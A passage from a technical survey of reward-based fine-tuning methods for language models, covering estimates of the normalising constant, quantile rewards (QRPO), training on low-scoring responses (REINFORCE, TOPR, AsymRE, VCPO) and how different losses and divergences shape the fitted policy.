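Ẑ(x) = Σ π₀(yⱼ|x) exp(rⱼ/β),

where the sum runs over the dataset's responses to prompt x. The summand is the one in the definition of Z(x), but the definition sums over every possible response. The estimate therefore treats the dataset as the whole response space.

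The consequences are clearest with one response per prompt, the setting for which Faye and colleagues propose the method. The sum then has a single term, so

log Ẑ(x) = log π₀(y|x) + r(x,y)/β.

The regression target for the log-ratio is r/β − log Ẑ(x), which equals −log π₀(y|x) because the reward cancels. The log-ratio equals this target only when π(y|x) = 1, so the loss trains the model to write that exact response every time, even if a user gave it a thumbs down. If the toy dataset held only A, the worst response, A's target probability would be 1.

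With several responses per prompt, the target probabilities of those responses sum to one, so any other text has a target probability of zero. This is correct in the toy case when all four responses are included. With only C and D, their targets are 0.424 and 0.576, which leaves zero for the other two responses.

For real text, the main effect is to push the model to make every response in the dataset much more likely. Suppose four responses have log-probabilities of −60, −120, −200 and −250 under the reference policy and rewards between −1 and 1, with β = 1. The first response dominates the sum, so log Ẑ(x) is about −60 plus that response's reward, and all four target log-ratios lie between 58 and 62. Training therefore starts out close to supervised fine-tuning on all the responses, good and bad, with small adjustments for reward.

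Faye and colleagues tested RPO on UltraFeedback using Flan-T5 models from 2022 with 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters. RPO's answers beat DRO's in 83% to 85% of comparisons judged by a Mistral model, and in 65% to 75% of those judged by a Llama model. RPO also beat KTO at every size. It scored higher than DRO on measures of overlap with 1,000 UltraFeedback responses that had received the top reward of 10.

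Imitation could explain these results. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of chat models, many of which probably write fuller answers than Flan-T5, and supervised fine-tuning most directly improves overlap with such responses. The "SFT" baseline appears to be the instruction-tuned starting model, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same UltraFeedback responses would be a better control.

Two further results fit this explanation. Changing β from 0.1 to 5 barely affected the overlap scores, and for the middle-sized model, ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, stayed between 0.314 and 0.316. Removing the estimated constant lowered it to about 0.20, and the judges preferred the full method more than 90% of the time. Faye and colleagues conclude that normalisation is essential, but without the constant the standardised rewards become the targets, so the large upward push disappears and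 every response with a below-average reward is pushed down. The ablation therefore shows that the push matters, but it isn't evidence that Ẑ(x) is accurate.

Averaging exp(r/β) without the reference probabilities wouldn't help when each prompt has only one response, because a single score isn't enough to tell whether a response is good for its prompt. The estimate of V(x) would equal that response's reward, so every target log-ratio would be zero and the policy would stay where it started.

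### Turning rewards into ranks

Matrenok and colleagues' Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) supplies the missing comparison by ranking each response against samples from the reference policy. It also computes the normalising constant exactly. The derivation starts from the fact that two responses with the same reward contribute the same factor, exp(r/β), to Z(x). The distribution of rewards under the reference policy is therefore enough to calculate Z(x).

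That distribution usually differs from prompt to prompt and has no simple formula. QRPO replaces each reward with its quantile,

q(x,y) = the share of the reference policy's responses to x whose reward is at most r(x,y).

If the rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because by definition 30% of those responses have a quantile of at most 0.3, and so on. The constant for the new reward is then the average of exp(t/β) over a uniform distribution:

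Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 ).

This is the same for every prompt and every reward function. The loss is DRO's with both unknowns filled in:

L = E[ ( q(x,y) − β log Z − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) )² ].

The method needs one training response per prompt and no value network, though estimating the quantile requires some scored reference samples. Because quantiles always run from 0 to 1, a given β has a similar meaning across tasks.

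At β = 0.1, Z is 0.1 × (22,026 − 1), or about 2,203, and β log Z is 0.77. A response must therefore score higher than about 77% of the reference policy's responses to gain probability. For a response at the 0.9 quantile, the target log-ratio is (0.9 − 0.77)/0.1 ≈ 1.3, so the response should become about 3.7 times as likely. The break-even quantile rises to 0.95 at β = 0.01 and 0.99 at β = 0.001.

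If the training responses come from the reference policy, most of them should lose probability. Matrenok and colleagues observed this at every β they tested, from 0.0001 to 0.1. They also trained on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At β = 0.1 the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while at β = 0.01 and below both became less likely, as expected from the thresholds. Fitting QRPO's target can therefore require good responses to lose probability, which is a warning sign under DPO.

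QRPO's target policy resembles best-of-N selection, in which the reference policy writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. That procedure multiplies the probability of a response at quantile t by N·t^(N−1). The closest match is N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 at β = 0.1:

| Quantile | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRPO at β = 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
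| Best of 11 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.0 |

Using log q as the reward reproduces best-of-N exactly, with Z = β/(β + 1). Matrenok and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this did slightly worse than using q. Any other function f of the quantile works if the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1 is finite, so a developer can, for example, restore a bell-shaped distribution of rewards. At small β, the choice of function makes little difference to the target apart from rescaling β, because only the top quantiles matter and a smooth function with a positive slope at 1 is nearly linear over that short range.

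### Why a rank is easier to estimate than Z

Matrenok and colleagues give a figure of about 10⁴⁰ samples for estimating Z(x) directly at β = 0.1. This comes from the variance of exp(r/β) when rewards are normally distributed. For rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the variance is (exp(1/β²) − 1) times the squared mean. Averaging n samples divides the variance by n, so the error is at least as large as the mean until n reaches about exp(100). That is closer to 10⁴³ than to 10⁴⁰, but neither number of samples is feasible. Mathematics problems scored on correctness avoid the difficulty because no response can score above 1.

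The standard error of a quantile q estimated from n reference samples is √(q(1−q)/n), which is never more than 0.5/√n. With ten samples and a true quantile of 0.9, it is 0.095. Ranking keeps the required sample size from exploding, but the target log-ratio still contains this error divided by β. At β = 0.1, a response's target probability could easily be 2.6 times too high or too low, and at β = 0.001 the error in the log-ratio would be 95.

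Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference samples while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Magpie-Air chat dataset. When the reference policy had written the training responses, the trained model's average reward rose steadily with more samples. When a stronger model had written them, one to three samples were enough, and adding more helped little. The stronger model's responses beat nearly everything the reference policy writes, so their estimated quantiles are close to 1 however many samples are used.

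The better source of training responses depended on β. At β = 0.1, the reference policy's own responses gave better results than the stronger model's, even with few reference samples. At β = 0.003, the stronger model's responses gave the highest reward of all, and the reference policy's own responses came close only with many reference samples. One would expect this pattern if a small β magnifies errors in the quantile.

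For their main chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues used three reference samples per prompt on UltraFeedback and one on Magpie-Air. With a single sample, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the target log-ratio is +2.3 if the response scores at least as high as the reference sample and −7.7 if it doesn't. This reduces the reward model's graded score to a yes-or-no label, much like those QRPO was designed to improve on. Good results with one sample are therefore weak evidence for the value of graded scores.

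### What ranks discard

Even an exact quantile loses the size of the differences between rewards. In the toy case, the rewards of A, B, C and D are one point apart, but their quantiles are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The gaps between these quantiles are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 because each gap depends on how common the better response is. The quantiles would be the same if D's reward were 30 instead of 3.

Ranks also can't distinguish between responses that beat everything the reference policy writes, because they all have a quantile of 1. As the policy improves, more of its responses fall into this group. Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and updating the reference policy between them, which restores the distinctions but also changes the training target.

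The toy quantiles aren't uniform either, since only four values occur. At β = 0.1, the correct constant is

0.4 exp(4) + 0.3 exp(7) + 0.2 exp(9) + 0.1 exp(10) ≈ 4,174,

compared with 2,203 from the formula. Using the formula gives target probabilities that add up to 1.90. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value from reference samples and computing the sum directly. With the correct constant, the targets are 0.005 for A, 0.079 for B, 0.388 for C and 0.528 for D.

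Ties are most damaging when rewards are only right or wrong. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, the uniform formula sets the target probability of every correct response to ten times its original value, so these probabilities would sum to 5. With the corrected constant, each target is about twice the original value, and the sum is just below 1.

Correcting the constant leaves another problem, which is that QRPO rewards correct responses less on harder questions. If the success rate is p, a correct response has a quantile of 1 and an incorrect one has a quantile of 1 − p, so the gap between them is only p. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the target raises the odds of a correct response by a factor of exp(0.1), or about 10%. The original rewards of 1 and 0 would raise them by a factor of exp(10). Counting only strictly worse responses would change the gap to 1 − p and remove this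 effect, but the published definition counts ties.

Matrenok and colleagues focus on rewards they can treat as continuous, including the share of tests a program passes. Many programs pass every test or none, so ties are probably common there too. Matrenok and colleagues leave open how noisy the method is when the reward takes only a few distinct values.

### Linking the constants of different prompts

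The methods described so far handle each prompt's constant separately. In *Reward Alignment Optimization*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2026) connect the constants of prompts that begin with the same text, a principle they call prefix consistency. Their method, RAO, uses a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response and trains the policy offline towards these targets.

The definition of Z(x) shows why such a connection exists. Suppose every response to x starts with some opening z, and treat x followed by z as a longer prompt. If the reward depends only on the complete text, grouping the responses by their openings gives

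Z(x) = Σ π₀(z|x) Z(x,z).

The constant for the short prompt is therefore a weighted average of the constants for its continuations. In the toy case at β = 1, suppose A and B begin with "No" while C and D begin with "Yes". The constant is 1.74 after "No" and 11.62 after "Yes", so the average is 0.7 × 1.74 + 0.3 × 11.62 ≈ 4.70, as before. At the target policy, the log-ratio of an opening is log Z(x,z) − log Z(x), so "Yes" should become about 2.5 times as likely. OREO's token-level training uses the same relation between the values of successive prefixes.

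Li and colleagues say prefix consistency lets RAO separate the differences between target rewards from the bias terms, prevent preferred responses from losing probability, and use reward information across prompts as well as within them. They report that RAO consistently outperforms existing direct alignment methods on several base models. But the identity above only relates unknown quantities to one another, so determining the constants still requires getting at least some of those quantities from samples, a model or an assumption about the rewards.

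## What low-scoring responses add and how they destabilise training

The squared losses of the last two sections lower the probability of a response when its current log-ratio is above the target. Most reinforcement learning for language models uses a blunter method, multiplying each log-probability by a weight, as in reward-weighted likelihood, but allowing negative weights for bad responses. The model can then learn from failures, which it can't do when all weights are positive. However, training on a fixed dataset may never converge.

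### Three sources of downward pressure

A term in the loss is a negative signal if a gradient step on it lowers a response's log-probability. Fine-tuning on scores produces such terms in three ways:

- A negative weight pushes the log-probability down with the same force at every step, however unlikely the response has already become.
- Competition inside a softmax, as in InfoNCA, pushes a response down only while its prediction exceeds its label. If the label is zero there is no exact stopping point, but the push fades along with the prediction, and the loss can't fall below zero.
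- A regression target, as in DRO or REBEL, pushes a response down until its log-ratio reaches the target, and pushes it back up if it overshoots.

Only the negative weight keeps pushing at full strength on fixed data. REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient algorithm (1992), shows what follows. It weights each sampled response by r − b, where b is a baseline. With samples from the reference policy and the average reward of 1.0 as the baseline, the weights in the toy case are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the objective is

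E₀[ (r − b) log π ] = −0.4 log π(A) + 0.2 log π(C) + 0.2 log π(D).

Suppose C and D share equally whatever probability A doesn't have. The objective is 1.56 when A's probability is 0.01, 5.2 when it is one in a million, and 92 when it is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, while the policy's average reward rises only from 2.475 to 2.5. Training can therefore keep improving the objective indefinitely by making one bad response less likely, which in a real network drives the parameters to extreme values. A stored dataset keeps presenting A at the same rate however unlikely the policy has made it. Le Roux and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise with fresh samples, because a policy that has made A unlikely hardly ever generates it again.

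### Where the removed probability goes

Lowering the probability of one response raises the total probability of the others, but the loss doesn't ensure that good responses gain it. Suppose each response has its own free parameter inside a softmax. A step that lowers C's log-probability then raises the parameter of each other response in proportion to that response's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

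For example, suppose that only D counts as a success and a batch contains a single failure, C, with weight −1. After one step of size 1 from the reference policy, the probability of C falls from 0.2 to 0.075. The probability of A, the worst response, rises from 0.4 to 0.496, while that of D falls from 0.1 to 0.092. In a real model, the largest gain in probability may well go to text that nobody has scored.

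*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is more severe when the penalised response is already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), which credits the finding to Ren and Sutherland, reproduces the effect in multiclass logistic regression, so it can occur without a transformer or language data. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole responses.

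Low-scoring responses are much safer to train on when the batch also contains high-scoring ones. If the batch contains D with weight +1 as well as C with weight −1, their effects on the parameters of A and B cancel. D rises to 0.26 and C falls to 0.07, while A and B lose only a little. Training on D alone raises D about as much, but most of the gain comes from A and B, and C still has 0.18. Le Roux and colleagues derive this cancellation for the general case. Low-scoring responses can thus reduce an update's effect on text outside the batch.

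### Lowering the baseline

The cancellation depends on the average weight, which is the average reward in the data minus the baseline. If it is negative, unscored responses gain from each step, and if it is positive they lose. Following small gradient steps to their end in the toy case, with a free parameter for each response, gives:

| Baseline | Weights of A, B, C, D | Average weight | Final policy | Average reward |
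|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0, 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.17, 0.47, 0.37 | 2.2 |
| 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 |

Raising the baseline helps until it reaches the average reward. Above that point, whichever good response becomes more probable than the others gains further probability because of its lead. The policy then collapses onto C, although C is not the best response.

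To avoid destabilising training, Asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE; Arnal et al., 2025) sets the baseline slightly below the average reward. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards, with a success rate p and a baseline of p − δ, successes receive a total weight of p(1 − p + δ) and failures (1 − p)(p − δ). At p = 0.25, the two weights are equal when δ = 0, but when δ = 0.1 successes receive about 0.21 and failures about 0.11. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out that shifting the baseline, like adding a constant to the rewards under linear weighting, amounts to adding a supervised loss on all the sampled responses.

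Even after the shift, the objective grows without limit as the probability of any negatively weighted response approaches zero, although the probabilities settle in the toy case. Le Roux and colleagues show that a baseline guarantees stability only if it is no higher than the lowest reward. With such a baseline, no response has a negative weight, and training loses the information in the failures.

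Weights that add up to zero may not balance the loss. *ASymPO* (2026) observes that each response contributes its weight times its negative log-probability to the loss. When training runs on stale samples, successes and failures can drift to different log-probabilities, and their contributions then no longer cancel.

An independent test of AsymRE is discouraging. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a 2025 model, on mathematics with deliberately delayed samples. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks:

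| Method | Samples 32–47 updates old | Samples 64–79 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| AsymRE | 48.4% | 47.2% |
| MinPRO | 59.4% | 58.3% |

GRPO reached 57.8% without the added delay, so AsymRE recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the shorter delay and almost none of those lost to the longer one. Lei and colleagues tested an adapted version of AsymRE at only one setting. They moved the baseline halfway from the group's average reward to its lowest and divided by the standard deviation, whereas the original subtracts a constant. Because of these limits, the result is stronger evidence against their version than against the underlying idea.

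MinPRO, the paper's own method, leaves the baseline unchanged and corrects for staleness. The exact correction for a token multiplies the probability ratios of all the tokens up to and including it. MinPRO replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them, so tokens after an improbable step get little weight in both successes and failures. Using the full product instead gave 52.7% at the longer delay, probably because products over thousands of tokens often take extreme values.

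### Tapering the push on failures

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the 2025 method of Le Roux and colleagues, makes a negative weight fade. It multiplies the reward of each stored response by a factor that depends on the sign of the reward:

- 1 if the reward is zero or positive
- min( 1, π(y|x)/μ(y|x) ) if the reward is negative

Here μ is the policy that generated the response. In the toy case with weights −1, 0, 1 and 2, REINFORCE always pushes A down with a force of 0.4. TOPR starts with the same force, but the force drops to 0.04 when A's probability is 0.04 and to 0.004 when it is 0.004. Once A is less likely than it was in the data, its contribution to the objective is −π(A), which cannot exceed zero.

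Other choices of the two factors give familiar methods:

| Method | Factor for a success | Factor for a failure | Objective has a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| REINFORCE on stored data | 1 | 1 | No |
| Full importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ | Yes |
| Truncated importance sampling | min(1, π/μ) | min(1, π/μ) | Yes |
| TOPR | 1 | min(1, π/μ) | Yes |

Le Roux and colleagues prove that any positive lower limit on the factor for failures removes the ceiling. They don't taper successes, because a correct solution that the policy rarely writes would then have almost no influence on training, even though the policy could learn the most from it.

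If the policy is flexible enough, the failures don't change TOPR's optimum. In the toy case, TOPR and training on the positive weights alone both end with C and D at probability one half each, because fitting the successes perfectly leaves no probability for other responses. Any benefit from failures must therefore come from the path training takes, or from how a real network generalises to text it hasn't seen.

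Training on low-scoring responses does seem to help. Le Roux and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write 16 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, then trained it on them for one pass with rewards of 1 and −1 and no KL penalty. REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its output was malformed. PPO made little progress because its clipping removes the gradient once a probability has moved by a fifth. DPO did better but stayed well below TOPR. TOPR's gain over training on correct solutions alone came mainly from problems that the model had previously solved rarely or never. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the starting model's accuracy.

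The taper matters most under difficult training conditions. Under the default settings, full importance sampling was as accurate as TOPR, although its gradients kept growing. When 60% of the data were failures and the limit on gradient size was much looser, full importance sampling raised the model's share of bad reasoning from 12% to 31%, while TOPR still improved on the starting model.

TOPR also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions to MATH problems. The share of correct verdicts rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, and unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. If these shares count unreadable verdicts as errors, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, so roughly half of the improvement came from better formatting. Using the trained checker to weight votes among 32 solutions gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for a plain majority vote.

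### How many failures to include

With rewards of 1 and −1, a baseline c gives each success a weight of 1 − c and each failure a weight of −(1 + c). If a share p of the data is correct, the successes' share of the total weight, ignoring signs, is

p(1 − c) / ( p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) ).

Le Roux and colleagues call this the effective proportion of positive examples. They varied it using two datasets of 50,000 solutions, one with 10% correct and the other with 50%. Accuracy was highest at an effective proportion of about 10–20% with either dataset, and fell markedly above 50%. The best range was the same on MATH.

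This looks like the opposite of AsymRE's advice. Setting the baseline to the average reward always gives an effective proportion of 50%, and AsymRE recommends a lower baseline so that successes dominate. For the half-correct dataset, TOPR's best range requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the average reward of 0. The taper probably explains the difference. It reduces each failure's effect once that failure has become unlikely, so training can tolerate many more failures. Without the taper, having more negative than positive weight leads to collapse, as in the last row of the baseline table. A baseline that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

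Developers can also set the balance between successes and failures directly. *AGPO* (2026) describes a weighted form of REINFORCE that multiplies the weight of every success by a constant. Le Roux and colleagues got slightly better results by choosing the data than by moving the baseline. Their sampling scheme generates 64 solutions per problem, keeps only the first correct one and fills the rest of the dataset with randomly chosen wrong ones. Over several rounds on GSM8K, this reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were too scarce to discard.

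In all these experiments, the model being trained generated its own training data at the start of each round. A dataset like UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, would be harder to use because TOPR needs the probability of each response under the model that generated it. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties when that model is very different from the policy.

### Controlling the variance of stale samples

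Importance weights keep failures under control but add noise, because a few responses can carry nearly all the weight. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that generate and train at the same time. In the runs that failed, the effective sample size fell first. The policy then moved abruptly away from the one generating the samples, and accuracy dropped.

Their method, Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), weights whole responses by π/μ, capped at 8, and makes two further changes. It multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the batch's effective share of useful samples, relative to the share in fresh data. If that share falls to a quarter of its usual value, the learning rate halves. It also uses the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient,

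b = Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖² rᵢ / Σ wᵢ² ‖gᵢ‖²,

where wᵢ is the importance weight of response i and gᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability. With exact importance weights, a fixed baseline affects only the noise in the gradient, as it does with on-policy data, so VCPO can choose its baseline for low variance alone. Computing the gradient norms adds 19% to the time per step and 14% to memory use.

| Task | Fresh samples | VCPO, stale samples | GPU hours, fresh and stale |
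|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 and 90 |
| MATH-500 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 and 93 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 and 169 |

The samples were up to ten updates old on the first two tasks and up to two on the third. VCPO roughly matched training on fresh samples and took less time. Huang and colleagues report a 2.5-fold speed-up on the tool-use task, but part of this came from stopping the stale run after 220 steps and the fresh one after 300. Each step was about 1.8 times as fast. In a stress test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training remained stable with samples up to 128 updates old.

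### When an update preserves the optimal policy

A stable method can still move towards the wrong policy. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) ask which updates would at least leave the optimal policy unchanged if training reached it. Their result depends on four premises.

1. The update averages ω(y) ( R(y) − b(x) ) ∇ log π(y|x) over responses from a data policy μ. The weight ω may depend on the whole response and on the current policy, but the baseline b may depend only on the prompt and the policy. R is either the plain reward or the regularised reward, r − β log(π/π₀).
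2. The data contains only responses that the reference policy could write.
3. Adding a token to a text always gives the same next state. This holds for ordinary writing but not for an agent whose tools return random results.
4. A policy is stationary if the average push on every next-token probability is zero, assuming that the model can adjust each of them freely.

Cao and colleagues call an update consistent if the optimal policy is stationary under it. This doesn't mean that training will find that policy.

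The proof is short. At a stationary policy, take the total of μ(y|x) ω(y) (R(y) − b(x)) over all the ways a partly written response could continue. The share of this total that passes through a given next token must equal that token's probability. Applying the rule token by token gives, at the optimum,

μ(y|x) ω(y) ( R(y) − b(x) ) = m(x) π⋆(y|x),

where m(x) is a constant for the prompt. With the KL penalty, the regularised reward of every response equals the soft value V(x) at the optimum, so R − b is the same number, V(x) − b(x), for all of them. If that number is zero, the update vanishes and ω can be anything. If it isn't, ω must be proportional to π⋆/μ, the importance weight of the whole response. Without the penalty, only the importance weights remain, except for responses whose reward happens to equal the baseline.

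The toy case shows how a wrong baseline can move the policy away from the optimum. Suppose the policy has reached the target at β = 1, the data comes from the reference policy, ω is 1, and the baseline is the average reward of 1.0 instead of the soft value of 1.55. Every response then has the same positive weight, 0.55, so the update is supervised fine-tuning on the reference policy's output. It raises A's parameter by 0.17 and lowers D's by 0.18.

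### Which methods pass

DRO satisfies the condition if its network has learned the correct value. REBEL satisfies it when the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same data distribution. This is because its loss then measures the variance of the regularised reward, which is zero at the optimum. Cao and colleagues analyse the same variance loss as a policy gradient whose baseline is the group's average regularised reward. QRPO satisfies the condition when rewards are continuous and its quantiles are exact.

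VCPO meets the condition through its importance weights, as long as the cap of 8 doesn't apply to any response at the optimum. This approach also works when tool results are random, which the KL approach in general does not. TOPR meets the condition in a narrower sense. If rewards are 1 and −1 with no baseline, the data policy restricted to correct responses is one of the optimal policies, and TOPR doesn't change it. TOPR doesn't meet the condition with graded rewards, since in the toy case it stops at an even split between C and D although D is better.

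As developers usually run it, GRPO fails on stale data. It weights tokens separately, clips the ratios, and uses the average plain reward as its baseline. The team behind the Kimi language models uses the same baseline in its method, which *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* describes as REINFORCE with a squared penalty. OAPL also fails, because its two temperatures put its estimate of V(x) at a different temperature from its loss.

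These methods can still work. When samples are nearly fresh, π/μ is close to 1 and the importance-weight condition almost holds. When the penalty is strong, the average reward is close to the soft value, and in the toy case the gap between them shrinks from 0.55 at β = 1 to 0.05 at β = 10. Many runs also end long before they approach a stationary point, so a bias at the optimum may never affect them.

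A deliberate bias can even help. Cao and colleagues analyse a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty, which misses the condition by exactly the shift δ. Their guarantee for the consistent variance loss requires data that covers every policy the model could represent. If δ shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts, their guarantee for AsymRE requires only data that covers the target policy.

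In the toy dataset with only C and D, neither the variance loss nor InfoNCA would penalise a policy for giving A and B 99% of the probability. The supervised term implicit in AsymRE's shift moves that probability back to C and D. It moves too much, since the target policy gives A and B about 26%, but the resulting policy at least produces only scored responses.

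## How the objectives relate and where their shared optimum fails

Exponential weighting, InfoNCA, NCA and log-ratio regression look quite different in code, but they all aim at the same policy. For a single prompt, each loss is lowest at the target policy π⋆ under three conditions: the policy can represent any distribution over responses, every response has one reward that the developer knows exactly, and the data is suitable. What counts as suitable depends on the loss:

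- Exponential weighting needs samples from the reference policy.
- InfoNCA needs data in which every response can appear, and its two constants must satisfy αγ = β.
- NCA needs the same coverage, along with α = β, γ = 1 and the exact Z(x).
- Regression needs the same coverage and a value V(x) that is either correct or free to adjust during training.

Training on real text breaks all three conditions to some degree, and the losses then lead to different policies.

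### The losses side by side

The third column below gives the coefficient on each response's log-probability gradient at the first step, with β = 1 and a batch containing A, B, C and D once each. A positive coefficient pushes the response's probability up.

| Loss | Quantity minimised | Push on A, B, C, D at the start | Does the optimum depend on the data distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | Forward KL, KL(π⋆‖π), for samples from π₀ | 0.03, 0.09, 0.24, 0.64 | Yes |
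| InfoNCA | Classification loss for picking the target's response out of a set | −0.22, −0.16, −0.01, 0.39 | No, given full coverage |
| NCA | Classification loss for judging each response alone | −0.11, −0.08, −0.01, 0.20 | Only through the estimate of Z(x) |
| Regression with the correct value | Squared error of the log-ratio | −1.55, −0.55, 0.45, 1.45 | No, given full coverage |
| Regression on all pairs | Squared error of differences in log-ratio | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | No, given full coverage |

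The pushes for pairs are proportional to the reward minus the batch average, and the rest of the table follows from the gradients in earlier sections. The signs matter more than the overall size of a row, which the learning rate rescales. Exponential weighting pushes even A up, while InfoNCA and regression give C pushes of different sign at the first step but end at the same probability for it.

This batch is a good test of the last column, since it contains the four responses in equal numbers and the reference policy does not. Training on it to convergence gives:

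| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weighting | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| InfoNCA, or regression with the correct value | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| NCA, if the model can write only these four | 0.082 | 0.162 | 0.314 | 0.443 |
| NCA, if the model can also write other text | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.190 | 0.258 |

InfoNCA and regression fit the target exactly. NCA comes close only if the model can write no other text, because its estimate of Z(x) is too high. Exponential weighting would also reach the target if each weight included the factor π₀/μ, which is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for D. For UltraFeedback, computing that factor would require response probabilities from 17 models.

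Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves the result for regression in general. Any data distribution with full coverage, and any fixed positive weight on each response, leads to the same policy, with no need for importance weights. A developer can therefore discard most of the failures without changing the optimum, as long as every response can still appear. But averaging exp(r/β) over the remaining responses would then give the wrong value.

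### Noisy rewards

The losses also give different results when the same response can receive different scores. In the earlier example, one response always earns 2 and another earns 0 or 3 with equal chance. Exponential weighting ranks the noisy response first, while regression gives it the true average of 1.5. InfoNCA, trained on pairs of the two at β = 1, averages the softmax labels and gives the noisy response an intermediate value of about 1.70.

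More data doesn't remove these differences, because they come from the shape of each loss. If the score is a single user's thumbs up or a single run of an AI judge whose scores vary between runs, regression is the only one of the three whose optimum is the policy for the average reward.

### When the policy cannot represent the target

Every network has limited capacity, so in general it has to approximate π⋆. Suppose a reviewer liked a film, and the target policy gives "very good" and "not bad" a probability of 0.49 each and the mistaken "very bad" and "not good" 0.01 each. A crude model that chooses its two words independently can't match this. The best it can do depends on how the loss measures the error:

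| Quantity minimised | very good | not bad | very bad | not good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(π⋆‖π) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reverse KL, KL(π‖π⋆) | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Squared log-ratio error, equal numbers of each response | 0.510 | 0.082 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Squared log-ratio error, samples from the target | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

(In the second and third rows, swapping the two correct answers gives an equally good fit.)

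Exponential weighting on reference samples minimises forward KL, which penalises missing a correct answer most. The fitted model therefore covers both correct answers, even though half its output is then wrong. The regularised objective corresponds to reverse KL, which penalises wrong answers more, so the fitted model concentrates on one correct answer and gives the other almost no probability.

Regression has no fixed place between the two, because it weights each squared error by how often the response appears in the data. Even with full coverage, the data distribution matters unless the network can fit every response. Zhang shows exactly how regression relates to reverse KL. Removing the factor π/π₀ from each reference sample's contribution to the gradient of the regularised objective gives the regression gradient. The two gradients are equal at the start of training, when that factor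 is 1, and then diverge.

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) measured this separation for the squared penalty implicit in DPO and similar losses. In a problem with four possible responses, the penalty's gradient on reference samples pointed in nearly the same direction as the KL penalty's gradient when β was large. The agreement fell quickly as β shrank, and the two gradients could point in opposing directions, but importance weights restored the agreement.

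### Choosing the divergence

On the policy's own samples, the squared loss behaves like reverse KL, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) proves that other losses on the log-ratio behave like other divergences. Let Δ be the log of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its target probability. Every smooth, strictly convex loss on Δ with its minimum at zero corresponds to one member of a broad family called f-divergences, and has the same average gradient as that divergence on samples from the current policy. On other data, the target policy still minimizes the loss, provided that the data covers every response the target can produce.

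Three members of the family show how the shape of the loss matters:

| Divergence | Loss | Loss at Δ = −3 | Loss at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | exp(−Δ) + Δ − 1 | 16.1 | 2.0 |
| Reverse KL | Δ²/2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Pearson chi-squared | exp(Δ) − Δ − 1 | 2.0 | 16.1 |

At Δ = −3, a response is 20 times less likely than it should be. The forward-KL loss penalises this far more than it penalises a response for being too likely, so it pushes the policy to cover all responses. The Pearson loss penalises responses that are too likely far more than those that are too unlikely.

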